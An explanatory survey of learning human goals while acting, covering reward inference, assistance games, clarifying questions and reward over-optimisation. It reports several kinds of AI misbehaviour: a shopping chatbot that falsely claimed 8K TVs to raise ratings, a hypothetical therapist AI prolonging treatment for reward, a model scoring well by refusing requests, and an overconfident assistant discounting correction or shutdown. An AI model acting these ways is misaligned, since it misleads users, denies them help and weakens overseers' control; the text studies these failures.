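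This part of the argument is admittedly a conjecture. If the brain produces behaviour by wanting things and planning how to get them, the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the wants and the plans. The result about opposite goals is firmer, since reversing a pair takes only a couple of minus signs. Even a small difference in length matters, because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability. However, the theorem does not show which of the two pairs is shorter.

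### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what is reasonable to want and how competently others pursue it, and call these normative assumptions. Researchers agree less on how many such assumptions an agent would need.

In the comments on Armstrong's post, a reader describes picking up a knife in the kitchen and using it to make a sandwich. If people generally do better for themselves than chance, that one choice is good evidence against a goal of being stabbed. Armstrong agrees that obvious assumptions exclude many reward functions, but he replies that a vast number remain and that many of these are simpler than the right one. In his view, adding assumptions until only the right one is left amounts to writing the reward function by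 hand. The reader thinks that making harmful reward functions rare among those that remain may be enough.

Both positions are reasonable, and which one is right probably depends on how capable the agent is. An exercise assistant that knows the direction and rough strength of its user's preferences will probably be useful, but the remaining errors could lead a much more capable agent to do serious damage. The assumptions can also be false. Another commenter asks what would happen if human actions were making the future worse than random actions would. An agent that assumed people were competent would infer that they wanted the worse future.

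Asking people directly what they want also requires an assumption. In the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post on learning a full utility function from human behaviour, one suggestion is to ask people what sort of life they want while they work out their values. The reply is that this assumes people could be mistaken in anything they do except answering that question. This may be a better assumption than most, but people are sometimes wrong about what sort of life they want while they work out their values.

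Assumptions are easier to get from language models, which learn from human writing full of judgements about what people want and where they go wrong. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses this knowledge to interpret demonstrations that come with an instruction. A language model identifies which features are relevant, and training then penalises the reward function for responding to the others. If someone guides a robot arm around a laptop and says "keep away from the computer", the method can ignore how high the arm happened to be above the table. When the instruction is vague, the language model uses the demonstration to clarify it.

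*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead collects behaviour on tasks where the rewards are known and learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour. These examples replace an assumed model of how people plan, but the method still relies on people planning in much the same way on new tasks. Both methods are consistent with the impossibility result because they use information from outside the behaviour they are interpreting. They make the problem look more manageable for everyday tasks, where common sense about what people want is usually right. Common sense is less reliable for an unusual user, or for outcomes nobody has written about.

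### Means mistaken for ends

Even a competent person's choices can mislead an agent, because people choose things for their consequences. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes vegetables but eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, health is her terminal goal, something she wants for its own sake, and eating vegetables is an instrumental goal, a means to it.

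In the three-state example described earlier, people praised a state because it was useful, and the agent came to value it for itself. Marklund and colleagues also prove that a slight confusion of means and ends can be enough. They write the learned reward function, apart from its scale and zero point, as a mixture:

$$\hat r=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta\,V_*$$

Here $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value function of the best policy, and $\beta$ is the degree of confusion. With the same numbers as before, the intermediate state's value is about 18.6 higher than the ordinary state's, although its true reward is −1. If $\beta$ is 5 percent, the learned reward for the intermediate state is just below 0 and the agent goes on to the goal. If $\beta$ is 10 percent, the learned reward is about 0.96, which is more than the agent can earn on average by going on to the goal, so it stays where it is. The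 agent's behavior changes when $\beta$ is about 6 percent. If the goal is worth ten times as much and the chance of leaving the ordinary state is a tenth as large, the behavior changes at 0.6 percent. However small $\beta$ is, the agent learns the worst possible policy if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

The example has two features that might well occur elsewhere. The agent cannot often revisit the rewarding state, and it can easily remain in a promising but unpleasant state. Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. A reward function learned from therapists' choices might reward each short success. A cured patient leaves and earns the agent nothing more, so the agent could earn the most reward by asking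 for one minute of restraint forever. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their formal definition of confusion is probably too strict for real systems.

Some rewards for intermediate steps are harmless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* discusses a well-known form that rewards the agent for moving to a more promising state and penalises it for moving to a less promising one. Staying in a promising state earns nothing extra, so the best policy does not change. Behaviour in one environment therefore cannot show whether these extra rewards are part of a person's goal, even though they may change behaviour in a new environment.

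Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, a set of lecture notes, describes a remedy that Marklund and Van Roy proposed in 2024. It gives each clip the score

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{\text{end}})$$

where $V(s_{\text{end}})$ is the value that the person expects to follow from the clip's last state. The method learns both $r$ and $V$ from people's choices, so Alice's vegetables no longer have to count as evidence of her tastes. It would need some choices in which taste and health come apart, such as a choice between two equally healthy dishes. The learned $V$ would also include any mistakes Alice makes about what is healthy.

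### Feedback before and after the outcome

Asking people for feedback after they have seen what happened can reduce the effect of such mistakes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compares this with feedback given before the outcome is known. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects when a conversation ends, so a chatbot can raise it by making the person too optimistic. Hindsight value is the benefit averaged over outcomes that a separate model predicts. That model may make errors, but it does not see the conversation, so the chatbot cannot gain by causing them.

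Liang and colleagues tested the difference on chatbots that advise shoppers. Each shopper has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can choose one of three products or buy nothing. The chatbot can see a table of the products' features, but the shopper has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. The score for a suitable product is the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so a shopper who pays $1,000 when an $800 product would have been suitable gets 0.8.

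The experiments trained small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 comparisons for each task. A larger language model played the shopper, predicted the outcomes and judged which of two chatbots had given better service. When it judged immediately after the conversation, training raised the satisfaction ratings while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none of the products did. When the judge first learned something about the outcome, both measures rose, and the chatbot told the shopper that no product met the requirement. Training on restaurant recommendations and course advice gave similar results.

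Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots, half with each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement and chose whether to keep it. Finally, everyone gave a second rating.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
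| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome hardly differ, so a developer who looked only at them would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, at least when a chatbot knows facts that its user does not. But the study covered only ten shopping scenarios, and participants chose among prepared questions and answers.

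The experiment also made the link between outcome and goal unusually simple, because the researchers gave each participant a requirement and wrote the formula for true benefit themselves. Hindsight corrected false beliefs about the product, but nobody had to infer what the shopper wanted from a television. For the fitness user, even the right time to ask about results is unclear. A new runner may be sore after a week, delighted after three months and injured after a year, and each report would favour a different plan. Liang and colleagues say that complex processes with several stages will need simulations that adapt over time.

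### Rewards that no observation reveals

Waiting does not help if the outcome never becomes visible. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Vanessa Kosoy distinguishes rewards that an agent does not happen to perceive from rewards that no experiment could reveal. For example, if Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to prevent malaria in Africa, she may never see the result, but somebody could measure it.

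An agent cannot always discover its reward by experiment. Suppose it has two buttons, one worth 1 per press and the other worth 0, and it observes the same thing whichever it presses. If each button is equally likely to be the valuable one, the agent can expect 0.5 per press, and even a million presses will teach it nothing about which button that is. An agent that knew would earn 1 per press. No learning method can close this gap, even though none of the agent's actions are irreversible.

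Kosoy avoids the problem by defining rewards over what the agent could in principle observe. If no sequence of actions could reveal a difference between two situations, they count as the same and must get the same reward. Kosoy proves that for every suitably continuous reward function of this kind, the agent can run an experiment whose result equals, on average, the reward of the situation in which the experiment began.

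The experiment may set back the agent's goal. One of Kosoy's examples is an agent that uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter lets it see inside but also sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips. To have any paperclips, it must keep the shutter closed most of the time and rely on what it learned from a few looks. The experiment does less harm in the case of a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. The robot can see which balls are gold but does not know whether gold is heavier, and it could find out with a single weighing. The designers have already decided that weight matters, so the robot only has to discover a fact.

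Kosoy's method has trouble with anything that happens after the agent is destroyed. A robot bodyguard that steps in front of a bullet will not observe whether the person survived, so the simplest version of the method assigns the robot's destruction the same reward either way. Kosoy could let the reward depend on these unobserved outcomes, but would then lose the general guarantee that the agent can learn to act well. Kosoy suggests instead bringing in an adviser who already knows which irreversible actions are acceptable.

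## Acting while uncertain about the goal

An agent that learns its goal by acting has to start before it knows the goal, and some of its actions affect how soon it finds out. Reinforcement learning models problems like this as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). In a POMDP, the agent keeps a probability for each situation it might be in. For example, a thermostat might keep a probability that a window it cannot see is open. Online objective learning fits this model if designers treat the true reward function as one more thing the agent cannot see.

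The full state is then a pair $(s,\theta)$. The first part, $s$, is the visible situation, and $\theta$ picks out one reward function from a list of candidates. The true $\theta$ stays the same for the whole run. The agent keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, which is a probability for each candidate, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the person does or says something:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,\pi^H(a^H\mid s,\theta)$$

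Here $a^H$ is the person's action, and $\pi^H$ is a model of the person that gives the probability that someone with goal $\theta$ would take it. Designers have to supply this model, which is the assumption that links evidence to goals.

A single policy then determines, for each situation and belief, whether the agent works on the task, asks a question or waits. Asking brings no reward by itself, so the agent asks only if the answer is likely to bring enough extra reward later.

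### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the fitness user says "book me the Tuesday class", and the gym has two classes on Tuesday, spinning and yoga. The assistant assigns equal probability to each. The right booking earns 10 points, the wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 1 because it interrupts the user. Booking immediately has an expected score of ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0. Asking first has an expected score of 10 − 1 = 9, because the assistant then books the class the user names.

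An assistant that maximised its current estimate of the reward function would not ask. Averaged over the two candidate reward functions, either booking has a reward of 0 and asking has a reward of −1, so the assistant would choose a booking at random. It would calculate that asking is worth 9 only if it planned what to do after each possible answer.

In general, let $p$ be the probability of the likelier goal, $G$ the gain from the right action, $L$ the loss from the wrong one and $c$ the cost of asking. If the answer is reliable and a mistake is final, asking pays when

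$$(1-p)(G+L)>c$$

The left side is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the difference the mistake would make. Changing one feature of the example at a time shows when asking stops being worthwhile:

| Change to the example | Book now | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 9 |
| The assistant is already 95% sure | 9 | 9 |
| The right class earns 0.5 and the wrong one loses 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
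| The user's answer is right only 55% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| The user can swap a wrong booking at a cost of 1 | 9.5 | 9 |

In the last row, the assistant does better to guess and let the user correct it, because half the time no correction is necessary. Waiting can also be best. If the user's calendar will show the right class by evening and the delay reduces the value by 0.5, waiting is worth 9.5 in the original example. An irreversible mistake would make $L$ much larger, so the assistant would ask even when nearly certain. All these calculations assume that asking reveals the user's wish without changing it, which may be false if the assistant can steer the answer.

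People seem to follow a rough version of this rule. In *Act or Clarify*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 118 people to rate how likely they would be to ask for clarification in various scenarios. In one, a friend wants a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Ratings rose by about 20 points out of 100 when a request became ambiguous, and by about 4.5 points when mistakes had worse consequences. Adding a third option made no clear difference. With equally likely options, the formula predicts a further rise, because the chance of opening the wrong cabinet goes from a half to two thirds. People may therefore be using a simpler rule, such as asking whenever they are in doubt.

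### The assistance game

The gym user only answers questions. In other tasks the person acts too, and may act differently because an assistant is watching. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a game between a human and a robot who share one reward function that only the human knows. Later work usually calls it an assistance game. It has these parts:

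- a set of world states $S$
- a set of actions for the human, $A^H$, and another for the robot, $A^R$
- a rule $T$ giving the probability of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goals and a reward function $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$
- a starting distribution $P_0$ over states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor $\gamma$

The game begins with a state and a goal drawn from $P_0$. The human sees both, but the robot sees only the state. In each round, both players choose an action, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The world then moves to its next state. The robot's policy can use only the states and actions it has seen, not the rewards.

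The robot always maximises the human's reward, and gets better at this as it learns what that reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with a robot that copies the goals it infers. If a person's behaviour in the morning shows that they want coffee, the robot should help them get it, rather than want coffee for itself.

In a small example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The robot watches the human make two items, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

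Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that a staple is worth 0.51 and the other item 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. A robot that expected the human to act this way would infer from the two staples that $\theta$ was below 0.5. It would then act on the average of the remaining possibilities, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

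The shared reward therefore gives the human a reason to teach, even though teaching isn't written into the rules. As a result, experienced users may violate ordinary inverse reinforcement learning's assumption that people are just doing the task.

### One policy instead of two stages

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compared assistance with the two-stage pipeline. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as showing that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning. One reason, for which *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) cites the same work, is that an assistant that learns and helps at the same time can reduce its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions.

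To see where the advantage comes from, suppose a user will run either a 10-kilometre race or a half marathon in eight weeks, but will not decide which for three weeks. The first four weeks of training are the same for both races. Each week of training earns 1 if it is suitable and 0 otherwise.

A two-stage agent that waits to learn the goal before doing anything has only five weeks left, so it earns 5. If it instead guesses at the start and never revises, it earns 4 for the shared weeks and an average of 2 for the rest, or 6 in total. An agent with a single policy starts the shared training immediately, asks in week four, and earns 8 minus the penalty for asking. Designers could make the two-stage agent do the same by telling it what to do while it waits, but they would have to work out for themselves which training suits both races.

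Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) point out in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* that developers often define rewards and collect demonstrations before training begins, when people are least sure what information would help the agent.

A single policy also avoids unimportant questions. If the user lives somewhere completely flat, the assistant gains nothing by learning how the user feels about hills. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function equally well might still have it ask. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) avoids this by choosing questions that help to find a good policy, even if the learned reward function remains inaccurate in other respects. Developers can therefore get some of the benefit without replacing the two-stage pipeline. But a reward function learned this way may be a poor guide if the assistant is later used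 somewhere hilly.

### Building a house from an unseen plan

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in small settings, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than $10^{400}$. An assistant helps a human build a house in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the human can see the blueprint. Each correct block placed or incorrect block removed earns one point, and each mistake loses one. Some of the work, such as digging out the foundation, requires very little knowledge of the blueprint, while the final decorations require a lot.

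Laidlaw and colleagues began with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The basic version contributed nothing to the house, and the best modified version built only 7 percent of it. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The reward was also noisy because it depended on the human's actions as well as the assistant's.

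AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero's network estimates which moves are promising and how good a position is. AssistanceZero's network also predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. The search needs these predictions because the true reward and the human's next move are unavailable to it. With the same simulated human as in the PPO tests, the assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

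The assistant can learn about a new house during the game, without retraining. In one case it built the walls too high. The human broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant inferred the right height and removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. The first learned to predict a human builder's actions without seeing the blueprint, much as a code-completion tool predicts a programmer's next line. The other started from the same model and received further training on recordings of an expert human assistant. All three worked with a more realistic simulated human:

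| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | n/a |
| Predicts the human's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

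This is good evidence that assistance games can work with far more goals than anyone could list. It does not show that they beat reinforcement learning from human feedback, because Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the full version of that method. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is hard for a person to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful. The developers also had the blueprints during training, so they could calculate the true reward exactly, which is not possible for most tasks. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one language model play the user and another judge whether the task was completed. The judge's score would be a proxy reward, with the usual risks.

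### Language models that decide whether to ask

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the assistance game to language models without extra training. Its method, REVOIR, uses a language model to generate several things the user might mean and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better the assistant could act after hearing them. The assistant asks a question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking, as in the gym example.

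One test involved household tasks, such as making an omelet for a user with unstated preferences about things like non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. An assistant fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50 percent, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, but it asked one eleventh as many questions.

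Another test used ambiguous factual questions. In one version the user could correct a wrong answer, which made answering first and asking later more attractive. REVOIR was the only method whose total number of questions and corrections fell in this version. Ordinary reasoning models did not adapt, and they generally asked for less clarification when allowed more reasoning effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer instead of considering whether they had understood the question.

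The users in these tests were also language models. REVOIR calculates the benefit of only one question at a time, so it could miss a pair of questions that are useful only in combination. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) instead builds the value of information into training, within the amount of effort users choose to spend answering.

### The cost of planning

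Planning with a belief about the goal takes much more computation than planning with a known goal. If a user has 20 unknown yes-or-no preferences, there are more than a million possible goals, each with its own probability. The agent also has to consider how its belief might change. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses to each, the next five steps could go 10 billion ways.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that a planner can treat the game as a POMDP with a single decision-maker. At each step, this planner has to choose what the human would do under every possible goal. With three human actions and 20 goals, there are about 3.5 billion combinations. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential growth by using the fact that the human already knows the goal. Its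 method also drops the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. Exact planning is still too slow for most assistants to do while they work. AssistanceZero and REVOIR both rely on approximations.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient learning algorithms with a performance guarantee, for a simpler game that repeats many times. In each round, the human sees a goal and acts, the assistant responds, and both see the reward. If both follow the algorithms, their average reward approaches at least 63 percent of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Halving any remaining shortfall from that level takes about 16 times as many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problems that most computer scientists believe to be different are the same.

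The guarantee is useful mainly as a sign of how hard the problem is. Real users will not follow an algorithm, and the assistant in this game sees rewards that the robot in the original game does not. The goals can change from round to round, but their order must be fixed before the game begins, so the result does not cover a user whose wishes change in response to the assistant.

### When the model of the person is wrong

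Better planning does not help if the agent misunderstands what people's actions mean. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot take turns placing blocks. The human and robot have already stacked one block on another, and the human wants one of two shapes. For shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order.

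Suppose the human wants shape A, but the robot gives it only a 30 percent chance. The robot assumes that people place blocks as they would if they were working alone. It expects someone who wants A to choose the side every time, and someone who wants B to choose it half the time. If the human places a block at the side, the probability of A rises to only 46 percent:

$$\frac{0.3\times1}{0.3\times1+0.7\times0.5}\approx0.46$$

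The robot still thinks B is more likely, so it puts a block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the human puts a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of B and adds the side block, so the human has no move that prevents the mistake.

A robot that expects to be taught can avoid this. It reasons that someone who wanted B would put a block on top, because that would leave no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning is optimal and takes little computation in a special class of games where one action can reveal the goal. In other games it may not be enough. Critics have also objected that such reasoning could make the robot more sensitive to mistakes about whether the person is trying to teach.

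People who are still finding out what they like are especially easy to misread. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this using a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In the paper's version, the person asks for an option, but the assistant decides which one they get. The person sees the payoff, while the assistant sees only what the person asks for.

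A beginner choosing between four gym classes might enjoy the first spinning class and ask for another. An assistant that thinks the beginner already knows which class is best will take this as evidence that spinning is the favourite and keep booking it, so the beginner never finds out that swimming would have been better. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, the person and the assistant can settle permanently on the worse option if the person always asks for whatever has worked best so far and the assistant always picks the person's most frequent request.

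They also trained assistants for simulated people who used different learning strategies. There were four options, each paying 0 or 1, and 50 rounds. The table gives the change in total reward compared with having no assistant:

| The person's strategy | Assistant with the right model of the person | Assistant that assumes the person already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
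| Repeats an option that just paid, otherwise switches | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that could turn out to be very good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plans almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that ignored the person's learning was worse than no assistant in every case but one. It was also overconfident. After watching just five choices, it had a worse estimate of the payoffs than it started with for three of the five strategies. Such an assistant would also give too little weight to later corrections, perhaps including an attempt to switch it off.

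The person who learns best alone is not always the easiest to help. Switching options after every failure is a poor strategy for someone acting alone, because even the best option sometimes gives no reward. But an assistant can tell from whether the person stays or switches whether the last option gave a reward, and can use this to learn which option is best. With the right assistant, a person using this strategy did nearly as well as a near-optimal planner acting alone.

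Designers do not know which strategy a real user follows, and an assistant trained for the wrong one often did harm. The assistant trained for the strategy in the first row was more robust, helping with all the first four strategies, but it made the near-optimal planner worse off. This suggests that even a rough allowance for learning may be better than none, but Chan and colleagues did not test this with real people.

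## Why supervised training pipelines fit the task badly

An assistant that learns its user's goal while it acts produces its own training data. Developers usually build reward models by supervised learning, which suits data collected in advance, such as a set of labelled cat photographs. Supervised learning assumes that examples come from a fixed source, that labels do not depend on the learner, and that every example has an answer. It also assumes that the measure of success stays the same and that training ends before use. None of these assumptions holds for a fitness assistant that revises its reward function every Sunday.

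### Feedback only on the plans it tried

If a program mistakes a cat for a dog, the label supplies the right answer. If the assistant recommends the wrong plan, the user's rating covers that plan and no other. Feedback of this kind is selective, because the learner's own choices decide which answers it gets. Suppose the user would rate three plans out of ten as follows:

| Plan | Assistant's first estimate | Rating the user would give |
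|---|---|---|
| Dawn runs | 8 | 6 |
| Lunchtime walks | 7 | 7 |
| Evening cycling | 5 | 9 |

The assistant recommends dawn runs in the first week, the user rates them 6, and the assistant lowers its estimate to 6. It then recommends walks, gets the 7 it predicted, and keeps recommending them. After ten weeks the log contains one week of runs and nine of walks, and the assistant's estimates match every rating in it. The user would be 2 points a week happier cycling, but another year of data on walks would not reveal this.

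The assistant needs to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action for what it might reveal. Cycling would gain 2 points in the first week and every week afterwards, but the assistant estimates that a week of it would lose 2 points. Other experiments will turn out badly, and the assistant cannot know beforehand which ones.

People can create the same kind of gap when they decide what data to collect. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early chat assistant. To find its weaknesses, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two at each turn. The resulting data covered bad replies thoroughly but contained little information about very good ones. A model could score well just by refusing, and it did not learn to explain why a request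 was harmful or to talk the person out of it, a skill that Bai and colleagues call "hostage negotiation". They planned to have crowdworkers pick the best reply in future.

Exploration can also make people's feedback more useful. An untrained robot moves at random, so its first video clips give people little to compare. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) first rewarded simulated robots for reaching positions unlike those they had already visited, before asking people to compare clips. Adding this stage to the older method of Christiano and colleagues improved results on two of three movement tasks.

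### Late and missing answers

The fitness user gives one rating a week, but the assistant may make twenty choices in that time. A rating of 4 does not show which choice was at fault. Copying the 4 onto all twenty choices would create twenty labelled examples, but most of the labels would be wrong.

Credit assignment means working out which actions caused a result. The assistant can do some of this by comparing weeks. If weeks with a late session on Wednesday average 4, and otherwise similar weeks average 7, the late session is probably the cause. Long delays make this harder. An injury in the third month may come from a habit that began in the second week, and the assistant will have made hundreds of other choices in between.

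Christiano and colleagues handled part of the problem by adding up the predicted rewards within each clip when comparing clips, so a judgement about a whole clip helps to fit the reward of every moment in it. They found each comparison of clips much more informative than a comparison of single frames. Lee and colleagues likewise got better results from longer stretches of behaviour than from single steps.

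People never judge most of the agent's experience. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, they judged less than 1 percent of it, typically taking three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model had to estimate the reward for the rest. If someone could not compare two clips, the method left that pair out. This is sensible for a few confusing clips, but it would leave a serious gap in the training data if the hardest cases to judge were also the important ones.

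### Labels that depend on earlier choices

A photograph of a cat keeps its label whatever the program predicts, but a user's opinion of a week of walks may depend on what the assistant recommended before it. The user might rate the walks 9 after a month of hard runs, when they are a relief, and 6 after a month of rest. If the reward model's only inputs are the plan and the rating, it will treat the difference as noise.

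Lambert describes a more general conflict between reinforcement learning and human preferences. In the standard theory, a given action in a given situation earns a fixed reward, but people's preferences change with experience. They can change even while someone labels a long series of examples, yet the usual methods treat each answer as independent of the others.

Designers can respond by giving the reward model the user's recent history, giving old answers less weight, and repeating some old questions. None of this helps if the assistant's flattery raises the ratings, because the new answers are then misleading too.

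### Old experience under a new reward function

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. Each stored experience contains what the agent saw, what it did, what happened next and the reward. The stored rewards are correct only while the reward function stays the same.

Suppose the assistant's log contains four weeks of dawn runs, stored with the original score of 12, and four weeks of lunchtime walks, stored at 10.8. As in the earlier example, the assistant then triples the weight on sleep. It tries one more week of dawn runs, which now scores 24. The average stored score for dawn runs rises to (4 × 12 + 24) / 5 = 14.4:

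| Plan | Average score in the log | Correct score under the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn runs | 14.4 | 24.0 |
| Lunchtime walks | 10.8 | 26.8 |

An assistant that learned from the log would keep recommending dawn runs, even though its new reward function favours walks. The change should have helped the user sleep, but it has made the early starts look better than before.

There are two ways to avoid this. Christiano and colleagues chose algorithms that learn from the current policy's recent experience and then discard it, because these cope better with a changing reward. But these algorithms need a great deal of new experience. Lee and colleagues kept the old experience and relabelled it, recalculating every stored reward each time the reward model changed. For the fitness assistant, this would mean applying the new weights to the recorded steps, sleep and heart rate.

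Relabelling significantly improved performance in a test with a simulated four-legged robot and 1,400 comparisons. On three movement tasks, with the same number of comparisons, the full method matched an agent trained directly on the true reward. The older approach fell short of its own counterpart trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 comparisons. A program that knew the true reward made these comparisons, so its answers were perfectly consistent.

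Lee and colleagues also acted as human teachers. A simulated walker trained on a hand-written reward function had earned the maximum score while hopping on one leg. It learned to walk on both legs when trained on 200 human comparisons instead.

Relabelling works only if the log contains whatever the new reward function measures. If the assistant learns in week nine that knee pain matters, it cannot rescore the first eight weeks if nobody recorded knee pain during them. The assistant's value function also needs retraining, since it still predicts the total reward under the old function.

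### When a held-out test stops measuring progress

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. These come from the same source as the training comparisons, so they measure how well the model scores responses that people have already seen. Once the policy's training begins, the policy moves towards responses the reward model scores highly, including ones nobody has judged.

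Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimising against a learned reward model. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of responses labelled using the gold model's scores, then optimised against each proxy while tracking the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise.

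One of their ways to optimise was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the proxy likes most. The gold score then followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the initial one, $\alpha$ is the rate of improvement at the start, and $\beta$ is how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, keeping the best of 12 responses raises the gold score by about 0.63. Keeping the best of 100 raises it by only 0.46, and the best of about 1,400 is no better than a response picked at random. For reinforcement learning, the term $\beta d$ becomes $\beta\log d$, but the gold score still rises and then falls.

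Training reward models on more comparisons produced better gold scores and less over-optimisation, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from the starting model had an effect like stopping training early, and did not improve the gold score it could reach at a given distance from that model. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the penalty may depend on their settings.

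Bai and colleagues found a similar divergence with human data. They split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. The reward models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. This test can detect errors specific to one half of the data but not errors shared by both, so somebody still has to look at the policy's latest responses.

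A single accuracy figure can mislead for the same reason. The final reward model in that project agreed with people on 74 percent of comparisons between responses from the earliest models, but on 67 percent for the newest models, because good responses are harder to tell apart. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) similarly attributes reward models' errors at high scores to training on the initial model's outputs, which are mostly poor.

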